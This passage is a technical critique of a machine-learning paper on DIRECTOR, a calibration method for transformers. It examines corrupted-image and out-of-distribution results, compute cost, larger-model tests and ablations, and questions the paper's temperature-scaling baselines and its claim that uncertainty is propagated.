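That conclusion depends on well-fitted temperatures, and at least some appear to be poorly fitted. CoLA has two classes, so a very high temperature brings every probability close to 0.5 and the NLL close to log 2 ≈ 0.69. The best temperature can't do worse than this on the validation data, so its NLL on similar test data should be close to or below 0.69, but the reported NLL after scaling is 1.10. The NLL is a convex function of 1/T, so a long enough search would have found the best temperature. The search may also have stopped too early on CIFAR-10, where the scaled transformer was still overconfident by about 9 points.

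A better temperature would probably strengthen the baseline in the table and might also reduce DIRECTOR's lead when both models are scaled. None of the methods does well on CoLA. Even the best version of DIRECTOR in the comparison has an NLL of 0.77, which is worse than answering 0.5 to every question.

### Corrupted and unfamiliar inputs

The CIFAR-10-C test adds 15 types of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. The table gives averages over all of them. Accuracy, ECE and AURC are in per cent.

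| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.7 | 24.3 | 2.36 | 14.7 |
| DIRECTOR from standard | 68.9 | 22.3 | 1.77 | 15.3 |
| KEP, all blocks | 59.6 | 21.8 | 1.72 | 23.8 |
| DIRECTOR from KEP, all blocks | 68.1 | 22.2 | 1.77 | 16.5 |
| DIRECTOR from KEP, last two blocks | 69.4 | 20.7 | 1.59 | 15.0 |
| Dropout | 69.7 | 19.6 | 1.85 | 14.5 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 69.6 | 17.5 | 1.28 | 14.5 |

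DIRECTOR improved the standard transformer's ECE by two points but slightly lowered its accuracy and worsened its AURC. It recovered most of the accuracy that KEP in all blocks had lost. The best-calibrated version of DIRECTOR was still worse than last-layer Laplace on all four measures, even though Laplace leaves the stack unchanged. Dao and colleagues left temperature scaling out of the comparison because they consider it a method for familiar data. Temperature scaling would have been a useful baseline, since these models are overconfident on both clean and corrupted images.

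On CoLA sentences from other sources, DIRECTOR reduced ECE from 32.0% to 28.7% when it started from the standard transformer, and from 30.3% to 17.5% when it started from KEP in the last block. The versions that started from KEP did better than last-layer Laplace, which reached only 29.9%, but their results varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 7.5 points for the one with KEP in the last block.

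Another test measured how well each model's output separates CIFAR-10 images from other kinds of images. The table shows the AUROC in per cent before and after replacing the stack.

| Original model | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.1 → 83.2 | 76.3 → 78.6 | 88.4 → 84.0 |
| KEP, last block | 75.3 → 90.7 | 77.9 → 79.3 | 85.6 → 89.4 |
| KEP, last two blocks | 88.3 → 92.1 | 77.7 → 79.4 | 88.4 → 91.4 |
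| KEP, all blocks | 77.2 → 79.3 | 76.2 → 79.1 | 77.0 → 86.8 |

Detection improved in all nine comparisons that start from KEP, but got worse on two of the three sets for the standard transformer. Last-layer Laplace scored 89.5%, 77.3% and 90.8%, close to the best version of DIRECTOR. The gains on CIFAR-100 images are small but consistent. On the house numbers and scenes, many differences are smaller than the variation between runs, which reached 21 points when DIRECTOR started from KEP in all blocks.

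### Cost

Training the shared network for CIFAR-10 took 1.75 hours, after 3.85 hours of training for the standard transformer or 6.5 hours for KEP applied to the last block. Unlike temperature scaling, this requires training data and a full training run. At test time, DIRECTOR used about 31% less memory than the standard transformer (0.10 GB instead of 0.15 GB) but took 27% longer. It was faster than KEP applied to all blocks and much faster than SGPA.

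The memory savings may not hold for large models. Dao and colleagues say that the shared network must be compatible in size with the original, so it grows with the model. ViT-Base has 86 million parameters and its replacement has 50 million, about as many as seven of the original's twelve blocks.

### The tests on larger models

Dao and colleagues took a ViT-Base that had been pre-trained on ImageNet, fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 and replaced its stack. The model's ECE fell from 18.0% to 1.6%, the largest improvement in the paper. Its accuracy also fell, from 97.9% to 97.2%, so it made a third more mistakes.

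An ECE of 18.0% at 97.9% accuracy must come mainly from underconfidence. Confidence is at most 1, so in an overconfident bin the gap between confidence and accuracy is at most the bin's error rate. Overconfident bins can therefore contribute no more than the overall error rate of 2.1 points, and underconfident bins must contribute the remaining 15.9 points or more. This puts the model's average confidence between 80% and 84%.

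A single temperature below 1 might correct most of this. Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 0.80 and divides the rest equally among the other nine classes. A temperature of 0.59 raises the answer's probability to 0.98. Real predictions vary more, so the correction would be less exact, but temperature scaling would have been an obvious baseline. The paper compares DIRECTOR only with the original model and doesn't report variation between runs.

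The result also fits poorly with the idea that DIRECTOR corrects confidence by carrying more uncertainty. DIRECTOR's ECE and accuracy imply an average confidence of at least 95.6%, so replacing the stack made the model at least 11 percentage points more confident.

For the language model, Dao and colleagues used Qwen-2.5, fine-tuned for sentiment classification on SST-2. They replaced only the last three blocks because replacing the full stack would have taken too much computation. The earlier blocks stayed deterministic, so the experiment doesn't test whether uncertainty can pass through a large model.

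The ECE fell from 5.9% to 5.5% and the NLL from 0.33 to 0.30. Accuracy rose from 93.005% to 93.119%. These accuracies match 811 and 812 correct answers on the 872 sentences in the public SST-2 validation set, so the two probably differ by one correct answer. With so few sentences and no repeated runs, the change in ECE could easily be due to chance.

### Propagated uncertainty or a new model

If the shared network imitated every step perfectly, it would have the same distribution over final features as the original, and so the same accuracy and calibration. The standard vision transformer's ECE, for example, would stay at 12.5%. DIRECTOR can therefore improve on the original only by differing from it, which could happen because it has fewer parameters, learns again from the labels or fails to copy some of the original's errors.

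An ablation on CIFAR-10 supports this explanation. With only the label loss, DIRECTOR reached 84.0% accuracy and 12.1% ECE, almost the same as the original transformer's 84.2% and 12.4% in that test. Putting 80% of the loss weight on imitating the mean features raised accuracy to 87.2% and lowered ECE to 8.5%. The covariance term was off throughout, so the improvement required no variances from the original model. The size of the gain is less certain, because Dao and colleagues chose the loss weights from a single run on the test data. Over five runs with the same loss weights, accuracy averaged 85.7% and ECE 9.7%.

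Training one network to imitate another's features resembles knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to match a teacher's output probabilities. When Dao and colleagues trained the same kind of diffusion transformer with ordinary distillation, it reached 84.8% accuracy, one point above its teacher. DIRECTOR was another point more accurate and, they report, also better calibrated. Matching the features therefore seems to improve on ordinary distillation, but a smaller student can be more accurate than this teacher without any random steps.

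Calibration also depends heavily on the design of the replacement. Using an MLP instead of the diffusion transformer lowered the ECE on CIFAR-10 from 8.9% to 1.4%, but also lowered accuracy from 86.2% to 81.2%. Both networks imitated the same standard transformer, so this difference comes from the networks themselves. Starting from SGPA, DIRECTOR gave better predictions overall, with accuracy rising from 75.6% to 82.7%, but its calibration was worse than the original's, with the ECE rising from 1.9% to 4.5%.

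The correlation between early and late features stays high in DIRECTOR but not in KEP. Dao and colleagues take this as evidence that the shared network preserves relationships between blocks that the original learned in training. But high correlation is a poor test of this, because a network that returned its input unchanged would have a correlation of 1 between all its layers. Noise also affects the result. Adding independent noise with a variance of 0.7 to a feature with a variance of 1 reduces its correlation with the original feature to 0.77, so DIRECTOR's correlation might be higher only because it adds less noise than KEP. A faithful copy should match the standard transformer's own correlations, so the comparison needs those as a reference.

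DIRECTOR shares one network between its steps, but given the current features, it still draws independent noise at each step, as a stack of separate Gaussian processes does. In both models, early noise affects later features only through the steps in between. DIRECTOR's shared weights are fixed, so its random draws don't represent uncertainty about the weights.

Ensembles provide a rough check on that missing uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, a single DIRECTOR model had an ECE of 9.7%, compared with 1.7% for an ensemble of DIRECTOR models and 2.7% for an ensemble of standard vision transformers. Combining separately trained DIRECTOR models therefore still reduces calibration error a great deal, which would be surprising if one model already accounted for most of the disagreement between them.

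The best evidence for propagation comes from the versions that start from KEP, because these have variances to copy. They detected unfamiliar images better than their originals in every comparison, and their calibration on CoLA improved much more than that of the version that starts from a standard transformer. However, Dao and colleagues used different loss weights for them (0.5 for the means, 0.2 for the covariances and 0.3 for the labels), so the copied variances may not be the cause of these improvements.

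The CoLA ablation suggests that the calibration comes from the other loss terms. With a weight of 0.05 on the covariances, the ECE was 6.0% when the means had most of the remaining weight and 15.5% when the labels did. Every setting included the covariance term. Training the KEP versions without it and running the finished models with their noise set to zero would show whether their calibration depends on the variances at all.
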